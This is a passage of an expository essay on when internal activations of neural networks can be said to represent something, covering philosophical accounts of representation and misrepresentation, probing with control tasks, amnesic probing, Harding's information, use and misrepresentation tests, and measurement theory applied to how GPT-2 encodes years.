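# Criteria for attributing representational content to the internal activations of neural networks

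## What it means to say that a network represents something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by computing long lists of numbers in between. Researchers routinely describe these internal states as representing things, such as the year a sentence mentions, the position of a piece on a game board, or whether a statement is true. People use these descriptions to explain why a network answered as it did, and some hope to use them to detect when a network's answer conflicts with its internal state. But the evidence for such a description is often only a statistical link between some of the numbers and the thing they are said to represent. Philosophers of mind have long debated what else must hold for a brain state to represent something, and the same question applies to networks.

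### Activations, vehicles and contents

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The vector a layer produces for a given input is its activation. A language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, produces one such vector per layer for every word or word fragment, and each vector may hold thousands of numbers. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input, so activations are the natural place to look for a state that stands for something about a particular sentence or image.

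Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation", whatever it does. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, and they distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what that state is about. In the written word "Paris", the ink is the vehicle and the city is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that the field's favourite term, "feature", sometimes means a component of the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Identifying a vehicle and identifying its content require different evidence. Researchers looking for where a model encodes the language of a text are searching for a vehicle, and after they locate a state they may still not know whether it stands for the language or only for the alphabet.

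The simplest candidate vehicle is a single neuron, that is, one coordinate of the activation vector. A direction is more general. It is given by a unit vector *w*, and the value of an activation vector *a* along it is the dot product *w · a*, to which many neurons can contribute. Several directions together span a subspace. A representation manifold is a curve or surface in activation space that contains the states for different values of one variable. For the hour of the day, it might be a closed loop, with eleven at night next to midnight.

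Early work on image classifiers found neurons that seemed to stand for red or for vertical edges. Other neurons responded to things with no evident connection, and many researchers came to believe in superposition, the hypothesis that networks encode features as almost perpendicular directions spread over many neurons. To find such directions, they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. But the dictionary depends on the experimenter's choices. Williams and colleagues note that different settings yield more or fewer directions, finer or coarser, and that nobody has a principled way to choose between them. In late 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable after all. In *Returning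 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Whoever is right, we still need an account of how what a neuron does relates to the world, even if it does only one thing.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a variable from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes *w · a + b* from the activations *a*, and training adjusts only *w* and *b*. For example, a researcher might collect a layer's activations for a thousand film reviews and train a probe to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones. If the probe does well on reviews it has not seen, the activations carry information about whether a review is favourable.

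Researchers use probes to read a network's activations without changing them. In an intervention, they change an activation during a run and observe the effect on later layers or the output. Three kinds of intervention recur in the literature.

- Removing information: delete the part of the activation from which a probe reads a variable. If a model loses the direction for singular and plural and begins to write "the keys is", it was relying on that direction.
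- Interchange: copy part of the activation from one input's run into the run on another. With a state copied from "The capital of France is" into the run on "The capital of Italy is", the model might answer "Paris".
- Steering: push the activation along a direction. Anthropic set a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge to an artificially high level in its model Claude, an episode that Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety* recalls, and the model became obsessed with the bridge.

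### Why a correlation is too weak

The most permissive account equates representation with information, so an internal state represents a variable whenever it depends statistically on that variable and the dependence is not spurious. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) work out the unwelcome consequences of this account in *Use and usability*.

If statistical dependence were enough for representation, nearly everything would represent something. Under this criterion, heart rate represents excitement, and green leaves represent past sunshine. Statistical dependence is also symmetric, so causes and effects represent each other. Every layer of a network with random weights represents its input, since any non-constant function of the data meets the criterion.

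Correlation also fails to determine what a state represents. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a darker one at a particular angle. Their firing correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects, and surface texture, so correlation alone can't establish which of these the cells represent. Neural networks raise the same problem, because a state that varies with the year in a sentence will normally also vary with the digits used to write it.

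The third problem is the most serious. Suppose someone wearing prism glasses that flip left and right reaches to the left for a cup that is on the right. The obvious explanation is that the person's visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But the flipped visual states depend on the cup's position exactly as reliably as the states of someone without the glasses, so a measure of information alone would not detect any error.

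The best-known information account, by the philosopher Fred Dretske, has this problem. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he defined a signal as carrying the information that something is *F* only if, given the signal and the receiver's background knowledge, the probability that it is *F* equals one. A state that meets this standard cannot occur when *F* is absent, so it cannot be mistaken. Requiring only a strong correlation does not help much. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* shows why with an example it tentatively credits to Jerry Fodor. A person looks out of the window at night, sees a cow, and takes it for a horse, so their "horse" state comes on. That state correlates with horses, but it correlates better with the category "horse, or cow at night". If the best correlate is the content, the state stands for the longer category. The cow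 belongs to that category, so the person has made no error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

The dialogue applies the example to activations. Suppose a network that cleans up noisy pictures contains a vector that represents horses, and a picture of a cow at night activates it, so the network paints in a horse. A researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if a horse is present will overlook this one. It will seem to have two unrelated meanings, even though it represents only horses and sometimes activates by mistake.

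The standard philosophical account of how a representation can be wrong appeals to function, an approach most closely associated with Ruth Millikan. A heart has the function of pumping blood, even when it fails, because pumping explains why hearts persisted through natural selection. The thumping noise doesn't explain this, so it is only a by-product. Likewise, a vector may have the function of marking horses because training shaped it to do that, and it malfunctions when a cow activates it. On this account, researchers can't determine a vector's function from the finished network alone and must also examine the training process, which does not always select for what they would like. A language model learns to predict text, so it may be performing its function perfectly when it continues a conspiracy theorist's essay with the claim that the earth is flat.

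A reader who commented on the dialogue rejected functions altogether and proposed looking at predictions instead. If the observer at the window thinks a torch is equally likely to show a horse's coat or a cow's patches, then "horse or cow at night" was a fair description of the state. If the observer confidently expects a horse, the state was wrong. This proposal is more practical for networks, because researchers can seldom reconstruct what training selected for but can easily check what a state leads to downstream. However, it assumes that the downstream expectations have contents of their own, which a full theory would also have to explain.

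### Information, usable information, used information

Baker and colleagues sort scientists' uses of the term "representation" into three levels. The permissive account just described is Level 1, representation as information.

At Level 2, a representation carries information that is useful for some goal, or that is in a format some later process could use, or both. A signal can meet one condition without the other. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, which matters to almost any task, but a linear probe cannot extract it because the brain has yet to reformat the signal. Conversely, a rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form even though the texture doesn't help the rat reach the food. Most probing belongs at this level, as does representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems by the pattern of distances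 among their responses to the same inputs.

Level 2 also explains what the later layers of a network are for, which is hard to see at Level 1. Information about the input can only stay the same or shrink along a chain of processing steps, but usable information can grow. Level 2 also allows some representations to be mistaken. Suppose that a patch of cortex responds to electrical sockets exactly as it does to faces. Judged by information alone, it represents "face or socket", which is the same problem as the cow at night. If we suppose that its task is to find other people, its response to the socket is a mistake. But the researcher has supplied that task, and Level 2 offers no way to settle a dispute with a colleague who supplies a different one.

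Level 3 is representation as used, where a state counts only if it affects what the system does, or at least affects other parts of the system. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, many of its neurons carry information about direction. Neuroscientists single out one area because experimenters have changed the monkey's judgement by intervening on it. For language models, Baker and colleagues require evidence that intervening on the state changes the output in a predictable way. An error at this level is a state that led to a mistaken action, one that would have been appropriate if the world had been different, as when a hand grasps for an object that isn't there.

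Causal evidence can also fail to settle what neural activity represents. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain triggers the snap at a passing fly, but they still disagree about whether its activity represents "food" or "small moving thing". An effect on behavior is also not enough to show that the activity represents anything. A stroke would alter the frog's snapping too, though not because of anything the damaged tissue represented. A claim about content therefore needs a particular pattern of effects that matches the proposed content.

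Baker and colleagues state explicitly that the later levels are not necessarily more correct than the earlier ones and do not simply contain them. An engineer who wants to adapt a trained network to a new task needs the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network used it. A strict demand for present use would also exclude the memory of someone who has learned a foreign phrase by sound alone, which does almost nothing now but will matter once they learn the language. In an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they think about representation and at which level they publish. Some reported thinking at a higher level than they publish at, and nobody reported the reverse. The sample was small, but the result fits a habit that is also easy to find in AI research, where papers describe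 evidence from a probe in wording that suggests the network uses the information.

Still, the evidence needed depends on the purpose of the attribution. Saying that a model gave a certain answer *because* it represented the year as 1732 is a causal explanation, and a Level 2 result is not enough to support it.

### Criteria from neuroscience

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) draws four criteria from the kinds of finding neuroscientists cite when they claim that a neural response *r* represents a feature *s*. Three of them have a measure from information theory. The entropy *H(s)* is the uncertainty about *s*, in bits; *H(s|r)* is the uncertainty that remains when *r* is known; and the mutual information *I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r)* is the reduction in uncertainty. The letter *n* stands for any other feature.

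| Criterion | Measure | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | *I(s;r) / H(s)* | *r* reveals the value of *s* |
| Specificity | *I(s;r) / H(r)* | *s* accounts for most of the variation in *r* |
| Invariance | *1 − I(n;r\|s) / H(r\|s)* | for a given *s*, *n* makes no difference to *r* |
| Functionality | causal evidence | later processes get their information about *s* from *r* |

An example shows how sensitivity, specificity and invariance differ. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be ripe or unripe, its wrapper is independently equally likely to be blue or white, and a brain area responds with a different pattern to each of the four combinations. If *s* is ripeness and *r* is the response, then *H(s)* is one bit and *H(r)* is two bits. Ripeness can be read perfectly from *r*, so *I(s;r)* is one bit. Sensitivity is therefore 1, specificity is one half, and invariance to the wrapper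 is 0. A probe for ripeness would score 100% on this area but would not show that half of the variation in the response comes from the wrapper.

Probe accuracy measures sensitivity and nothing else in the table. It gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, because a better probe might extract more information. So if a probe does better on *s* than on *n*, the activations do not necessarily carry more information about *s*, since the probe may have been worse suited to *n*.

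Confounds are the harder problem. If every red apple in an experiment is ripe and every green one is unripe, an area that responds to colour will appear to represent ripeness. Experimenters can check for this by holding colour fixed and testing whether the area's response still varies with ripeness. Pohl and colleagues call this conditional sensitivity, *I(s;r|n) / H(s|n)*, where *s* is ripeness, *r* is the response and *n* is colour. The test is impossible with these apples because ripeness never varies within a colour, which makes the denominator zero, so the experiment would need a variety that can be both green and ripe.

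*Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, applies this test to uncertainty. When people judge the tilt of a striped pattern, they are less certain the fainter the pattern is. A neural state that encodes uncertainty about the tilt should therefore change with the image's contrast, but so should a state that merely encodes contrast. To tell the two apart, experimenters can keep the contrast constant and vary the uncertainty in other ways, for instance by adding random noise to the pixels or by using oblique stripes, which people judge less surely than upright ones. Only a state that encodes uncertainty should then change. (The 2023 paper calls this test "specificity", a word that has a different meaning in the 2026 scheme.) A stricter version holds the whole image fixed and tests whether the uncertainty read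 from the brain still predicts how the person behaves.

Showing that a representation is functional requires causal evidence, because an area can receive a copy of the signal and correlate with both the apple's ripeness and the decision to eat it, yet play no part in that decision. Passive recording cannot rule this out for certain, but interventions can. They are far easier in an artificial network, where researchers can change any activation, than in a brain.

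The table has no separate row for error, but Pohl and colleagues allow for it. People who are bad at identifying trees often mistake other trees for beeches, so their "beech" state has a sensitivity well below 1, yet tree species may still be the feature to which the state is most sensitive. A rule that assigns content by greatest sensitivity is vulnerable to the case of the cow at night, because the state is surely more sensitive to whether a tree *looks like a beech to this person* than to whether it is one. We need a further reason to prefer the species as the content, and the main candidates are function and use.

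### Four conditions

Four conditions emerge from these debates, and each of the ten cases that follow puts one or more of them to the test.

- The information condition: the internal state depends statistically on the variable, and not only through some third factor.
- The use condition: the network's later computation depends on the state because of the information it carries.
- The error condition: the state can be wrong about the variable, and such errors help to explain the network's mistakes.
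- The structure condition: relations among the values of the variable, such as order or distance, have a counterpart in relations among the internal states.

The first three are close to the criteria that the philosopher Harding turned into tests for language models in 2023. The fourth, the least settled, comes from a rival tradition that ties content to structural correspondence, like that between a map and its terrain. Baker and colleagues mention preserved structure only as one format that can make information usable. There is dispute over whether preserved structure is necessary for representation, sufficient for it, or just a frequent by-product of learning, and over how much structure to require. The distinction between "true" and "false" has hardly any structure to preserve, whereas years have an order and distances between them.

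On one view, talk of representations is only a useful stance. Scientists describe a system this way because it helps them predict and control it, and nothing in the system settles whether it "really" represents. Baker and colleagues think that having several legitimate notions of representation makes this dispute much less important, at least for explanation in neuroscience. Experiments can still determine whether a system has the structure that a given claim attributes to it. The four conditions also matter on the stance view, because a description that fails them can lead to wrong predictions. For example, someone who describes a state as standing for the year, when later layers don't use it, will wrongly expect an edit to that state to change the model's answer.

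## Word classes in text models: what a successful probe shows

Much of the early work with probes concerned grammar. Every word in an English sentence belongs to a class such as noun, verb or determiner ("the", "a"), and linguists had already labelled large collections of text by hand, so researchers had correct answers to train a probe on. The word alone is usually enough to identify its class, but "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love cheese". A network that separates these cases must take the neighbouring words into account. Around 2019, many researchers trained probes to find out whether text models had learned these distinctions from raw text. Those models are long out of date, but the arguments about what a probe's score means apply equally to current ones.

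### A probing experiment

Hewitt and Liang (2019) followed the usual steps in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used about 40,000 English sentences from the Penn Treebank, which tags every word with one of 45 word classes. They ran the sentences through ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in its context, without changing its weights, and kept each word's activation vector from the first contextual layer. Then they trained a linear probe to assign a probability to each tag based on that vector. On sentences outside the training set, the probe's top choice was right 97.2% of the time.

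That figure means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline always guesses the most common tag. A much stronger one passes ELMo's context-free word vectors through untrained layers with random weights. A linear probe on those activations scored 96.3%, so what ELMo had learned about context added less than one percentage point. Most English words nearly always belong to the same class, so a probe that can identify the word can learn its usual tag.

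### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang built a control task to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They gave each word type (distinct word) a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. If "dog" gets tag 12, it has tag 12 in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

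Suppose a test contains 100 words, 95 of which also occurred in training. A probe that has memorised every training word's random tag gets those 95 right. If it also gets 97 real tags right, its selectivity is only 2, and a memorised word list could account for nearly all of its success. Another probe gets 96 real tags and 60 random ones right, so its selectivity is 36. It is much worse at memorising, so its success on the real tags depends more on how the activations are arranged.

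Hewitt and Liang found differences of this kind between probes with almost identical accuracy:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Probes with a thousand hidden units were common at the time. The usual way of restraining them, switching off random units during training, did not reliably make them more selective. Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers, because the linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which would make a probe more accurate there even if that layer encoded word class no better.

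Researchers still use the method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict, from a state in a language model's chain of reasoning, whether patching that state into a run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from the state's position alone. The control shuffles the true labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat their shuffled counterparts. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average lead was 0.284 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.263 in a Qwen model with 7 billion.

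High selectivity guards against memorisation by the probe, but not against other confounds. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property. A state that encoded only the last few letters of a word would help a probe find adverbs in "-ly" and plurals in "-s", but would help much less with random labels. The probe could therefore be highly selective even if the state did not encode word class as such.

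Low selectivity is ambiguous too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.5% on random tags, within 20 points of its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't help a probe predict random labels. But they can help, because the random label depends on the word and the activations carry the word's identity.

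### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave the opposite advice: use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Let *T* be a word's tag and *R* its activation vector. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information *I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)*. Nobody can compute *H(T|R)* directly, because that would require the true probability of every tag given every activation. But a probe *q* has a measurable average loss, the cross-entropy *H_q(T|R)*, which is never smaller than *H(T|R)*. It follows that

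*I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)*.

A probe underestimates the information in the activations by the average divergence between its probabilities and the true ones, so a better probe gives a closer estimate and a deliberately weak one gives a worse estimate. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the activations encode grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a false choice, since the probe can learn the task only from information in the activations. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language.

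They then argue that BERT, a 2018 text model trained to fill in missing words, almost certainly never gives two different sentences exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations would then contain exactly as much information about word classes as the sentence itself, and a perfect probe would reveal only something about English.

Their experiments support this. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. Their best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits using BERT's activations and 0.39 bits using fastText's vectors, so context added 0.16 bits of information, or 4.4% of the total. The estimated gain was slightly negative in six of the eleven languages they studied. BERT's activations determine the word, so they cannot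 contain less information about the tag than fastText's vectors do, and the negative values reflect imperfect probes and limited data.

Pimentel and colleagues are right if the question is only whether the information is present. Hewitt and Liang's preference for simple probes makes more sense as an attempt to measure usable information, and Pimentel and colleagues agreed that the field needed to define ease of extraction. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes one measure, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. This total includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so it penalizes complex probes without any tuning for selectivity. But information can be easy for a probe to extract even if the network itself never extracts it.

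### Decodable properties that the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks trained for natural language inference, a task in which a network classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected about 70,000 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tracking tense can't help a network trained on these pairs, since tense never varies. For comparison, they trained a second network on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense.

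The probes did about equally well after ordinary training and past-tense training. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense training (guessing would give 50%). When the researchers instead held the subject's number (singular or plural) constant, the figures were 79.5% and 78.8%. The probe's training data did not include the test words associated with each property, so memorising those words can't explain the result.

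Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors used to initialize the networks. In networks trained on the full data, replacing these with random vectors cut the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe of a trained network may therefore be measuring information learned in an earlier training task. Even without pre-trained vectors, however, accuracy stayed above chance and hardly depended on whether tense had varied in training.

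The researchers then built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at a random place in half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information its task doesn't require.

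These experiments show only that a property was useless during training. The finished network may still respond to the property, even if doing so does not improve its performance. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it responds.

### Removing word class from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from BERT's activations and measured how well the model could still predict words. They first trained a linear probe for a grammatical property. Then they projected the activations onto the null space of the probe's weight matrix *W*, the set of vectors that *W* maps to zero, which removed everything the probe used. They repeated this with new probes trained on the remaining activations until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than a percentage point.

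Any large deletion could damage a network, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions. They made the deletions in the final layer. If deleting random directions does as much harm, the experiment gives no evidence that the network uses the property. In the results below, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, so its accuracy was high before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deletion | After random deletion |
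|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Word class, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Deleting information about word class harmed BERT far more than deleting random directions did. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase quite well, but deleting that information did no harm, which shows that information can be decodable without being used. The result for grammatical relations (subject, object and so on) is much less convincing, because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, and deleting that many at random also does severe damage.

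As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tag back to the damaged network and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered completely for the 12-tag version of word class, so the loss of the tag was enough to explain the damage. It reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the deletion had also removed other information.

The kinds of mistake a model makes are better evidence than its overall accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word to be predicted and deleted information about word class, BERT's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In the sentences they inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". A network without information about word class should make this kind of mistake, putting a verb or an adjective where the grammar requires a conjunction,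 preposition or determiner.

The phrase result is limited to the final layer, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Even in the final layer, deleting phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about a point when the word was masked, slightly more than random deletion did. They also report no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to BERT, but they compared only six properties, too few to establish much.

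The name "amnesic" is also an overstatement, because the method deletes only what a linear probe can read. The developers of the deletion procedure showed that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards. BERT's later layers could recover it too. When Elazar and colleagues deleted word class from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, linear probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points.

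By late 2026 the distinction between information that can be decoded from a network and information the network uses was standard. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its principles for studying networks and cites both experiments in support. The paper adds that when a researcher disables part of a language model, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect may therefore mean that the network did not rely on the information, or that later components compensated for its loss.

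### Harding's three tests

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* starts with explanations of models' mistakes. Suppose BERT has been trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation implies that BERT usually represents word class, and that it represented the class of "waltzes" wrongly. Harding proposes a test for each part of such a claim: Information, Use and Misrepresentation.

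The information criterion requires a probe that predicts the subject's number with an average loss below some threshold on new sentences. By the inequality above, a low loss guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between the activations and the subject's number. This information is a property of the whole pattern of activations across many inputs. A single vector is informative only relative to a way of decoding it.

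To test for Use, the researcher changes the activation for one sentence with an *ablate* intervention, which must make the subject's number less certain and leave information about other properties as it was. For example, after "The man with the children", a language model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Before the intervention, a probe might give "singular" a probability of 95%, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.29 bits. If the intervention lowers that probability to 50%, the entropy rises to 1 bit. Probes for other properties, such as tense and word class, should give nearly the same outputs as before.

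The state passes the test if the model's output then gets worse *in an expected way*. If "is" and "are" move to about 50% each, the model was using the subject's number. If the output changes to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the prediction may be worse, but the verb is still singular, so the change is not evidence that the model used number. Elazar and colleagues saw function words turn into verbs, which is an expected failure in this sense.

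To test for Misrepresentation, the researcher looks at a sentence the model gets wrong. Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 90%. A *correct* intervention changes the activation so that the probe's output moves closer to the truth, again without disturbing other properties. Harding measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is *−log₂ q*, where *q* is the probability the probe gives to "singular". Raising *q* from 10% to 90% lowers the divergence from 3.32 bits to 0.15. If the model then writes "is", the original state misrepresented the subject as plural, which helps explain the mistake. If it still writes "are", the mistake has another cause.

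This last test improves on simply comparing the probe's answers with the truth, because when a probe gets a sentence wrong, the error may come from the probe itself. The *correct* intervention links the error to the model's behavior. It also lets researchers apply the error condition without a theory of what training selected for, although they still have to specify the task that determines what counts as correct.

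### What the tests leave open

Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways a network's later layers might read an activation, since those layers do not contain a probe. An intervention counts as *ablate* or *correct* only if it has the required effect on *every* successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. Harding suggests that such probes should be linear and no larger than necessary, but regards both restrictions as provisional. In practice, a researcher trains several probes and treats them as a sample.

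Later layers are unlikely to recover word class from a memorised list, so a probe that relies on one is a poor stand-in for them. This is a better reason to use simple probes than the worry that a probe might "learn the task". It is compatible with Pimentel and colleagues' argument, which concerns how much information is present. The best-performing probe is still the right choice for measuring that.

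Leaving other properties unchanged is harder. Harding describes an intervention on grammatical number that also scrambles the model's analysis of the sentence's structure, so the model makes the predicted mistakes for the wrong reason. The deletion procedure that Elazar and colleagues used is vulnerable to this problem because it removes all linearly readable information about a property, which is far more than *ablate* requires, and does nothing to protect other properties. Probes for other properties can reveal some of the damage, and random changes of the same size show how much damage to expect, but nobody can list every property that matters. Harding accepts that if two properties are too closely correlated for any intervention to separate them, there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

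An interchange intervention takes the new activation from a real sentence, for example by copying the state for "The men with the child" into the run on "The man with the child". To avoid the difficulty this way, one must assume that the model represented the singular subject correctly and that the two states differ only in number. When the question is whether a state is mistaken, the first assumption needs its own evidence.

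Linear probes can be equally accurate but find different directions, and their accuracy does not show which direction the network uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evidence about a network usually narrows the possible explanations only to a class that fit it equally well. A probe's accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from a layer, which fits every explanation that allows such decoding. Suppose two neurons both have the value +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers read only the first neuron. Any probe whose two weights have a positive sum is always right, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). A researcher who found (0, 1) and edited the activation along it would see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the network does not use number.

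Real activations contain this kind of redundancy. Elazar and colleagues needed 22 rounds of probing and deletion to remove the 12-tag version of word class from BERT's final layer, because new probes kept finding it in directions that earlier ones had missed. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where a probe was accurate but steering along its direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. Deleting every direction that a probe can find makes a researcher less likely to miss the one the network uses, but each further deletion raises the risk of damaging something else.

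## Years in GPT-2: preserved order, preserved distance and the theory of measurement

We can use years to test the structure condition because they have an order and distances between them, which word classes lack. In GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the activations for the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost exact chronological order, but the spacing is uneven. A year in the 1990s takes up more of the curve than a year in the 1900s. Whether the activations "preserve the structure" of time therefore depends on which part of that structure we mean. Scientists faced the same problem when they asked what the numbers on a measuring scale mean, and their answer, the theory of measurement, helps here too.

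### What a scale preserves

Take a set of metal rods. Without using any numbers, we can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, and we can join two rods end to end. The rods, the comparison and the joining together form an empirical structure. Write *a ≺ b* for "*a* is shorter than *b*" and *a ∘ b* for the rod made by joining them. To measure length is to find a function *f* that gives every rod a positive number such that

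*a ≺ b* if and only if *f(a) < f(b)*, and *f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)*.

A map that preserves stated relations in this way is a homomorphism. The representational theory of measurement studies when such maps exist. The theory grew largely out of psychology's need for sound scales (Rizza 2025, *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*). Suppes and Zinnes surveyed it in 1963, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky greatly extended it in *Foundations of Measurement* (first volume 1971).

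The theory has two main kinds of result. A representation theorem lists conditions on the empirical structure that guarantee a homomorphism into the numbers. For rods, one condition is that enough copies of any short rod, joined end to end, will be longer than any long one. A uniqueness theorem describes how the possible homomorphisms can differ from one another. Any two scales for length differ only by a positive factor, such as the 2.54 that converts inches to centimetres.

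In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens had already sorted scales into types according to which changes to the numbers lose nothing:

| Scale type | Changes that lose nothing | What the numbers convey | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Order | A ranking of preferences |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Order and the ratios of differences | Temperature in Celsius |
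| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | All of these and the ratios of values | Length |

Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The second step equals the first on both scales, so their equality is a fact about temperature. But 20 is twice 10 and 68 is not twice 50, so calling 20 degrees Celsius "twice as hot" as 10 reflects only the choice of zero.

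### From numbers to activations

In GPT-2, years take the place of the rods and activation vectors take the place of the numbers. The values don't have to be numbers, since Rizza describes measurement scales whose values are sets of formulae. A more important difference is that a scientist designs a scale and can replace one that fails, whereas training has already assigned the vectors, so the researcher has to discover which relations they preserve.

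Numbers have a familiar order and addition, but activation space has many possible relations, including straight-line distance, the angle between vectors, position along a direction and distance along a curve. A claim of preserved structure means little unless the researcher specifies which relation is preserved. Even then, the relation may be less important to the network's computation than to the researcher's analysis, because later weights can compensate when someone rescales the activations.

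Preserving structure also requires more than carrying information. In an example of Rizza's, a string of 35 ones and zeros tells the receiver where three islands lie on a map divided into a five-by-seven grid. The receiver decodes the string by factorising 35 and drawing the grid, so the message can get through without a structure-preserving mapping. Likewise, a network could assign each year an arbitrary but distinct vector. A good enough probe could then recover the year, even though nothing about the vectors mirrored the order of time.

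In *Formats of representation in large language models*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory applies homomorphisms to the internal vectors of language models. He prefers them to stricter one-to-one maps because a homomorphism lets several vectors stand for the same thing. This suits GPT-2, whose vector for "1969" varies from sentence to sentence. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses scale types to classify measurements that people make of AI systems, such as sorting models by architecture. The mathematicians who studied the years in GPT-2 took their tools from metric geometry and do not mention scale types. Applying scale types to activations is therefore an analogy, and it is incomplete because a representation theorem derives a scale from conditions on the empirical structure, while the work on GPT-2 assumes that a suitable map exists and tests what would follow.

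### A feature as a metric space

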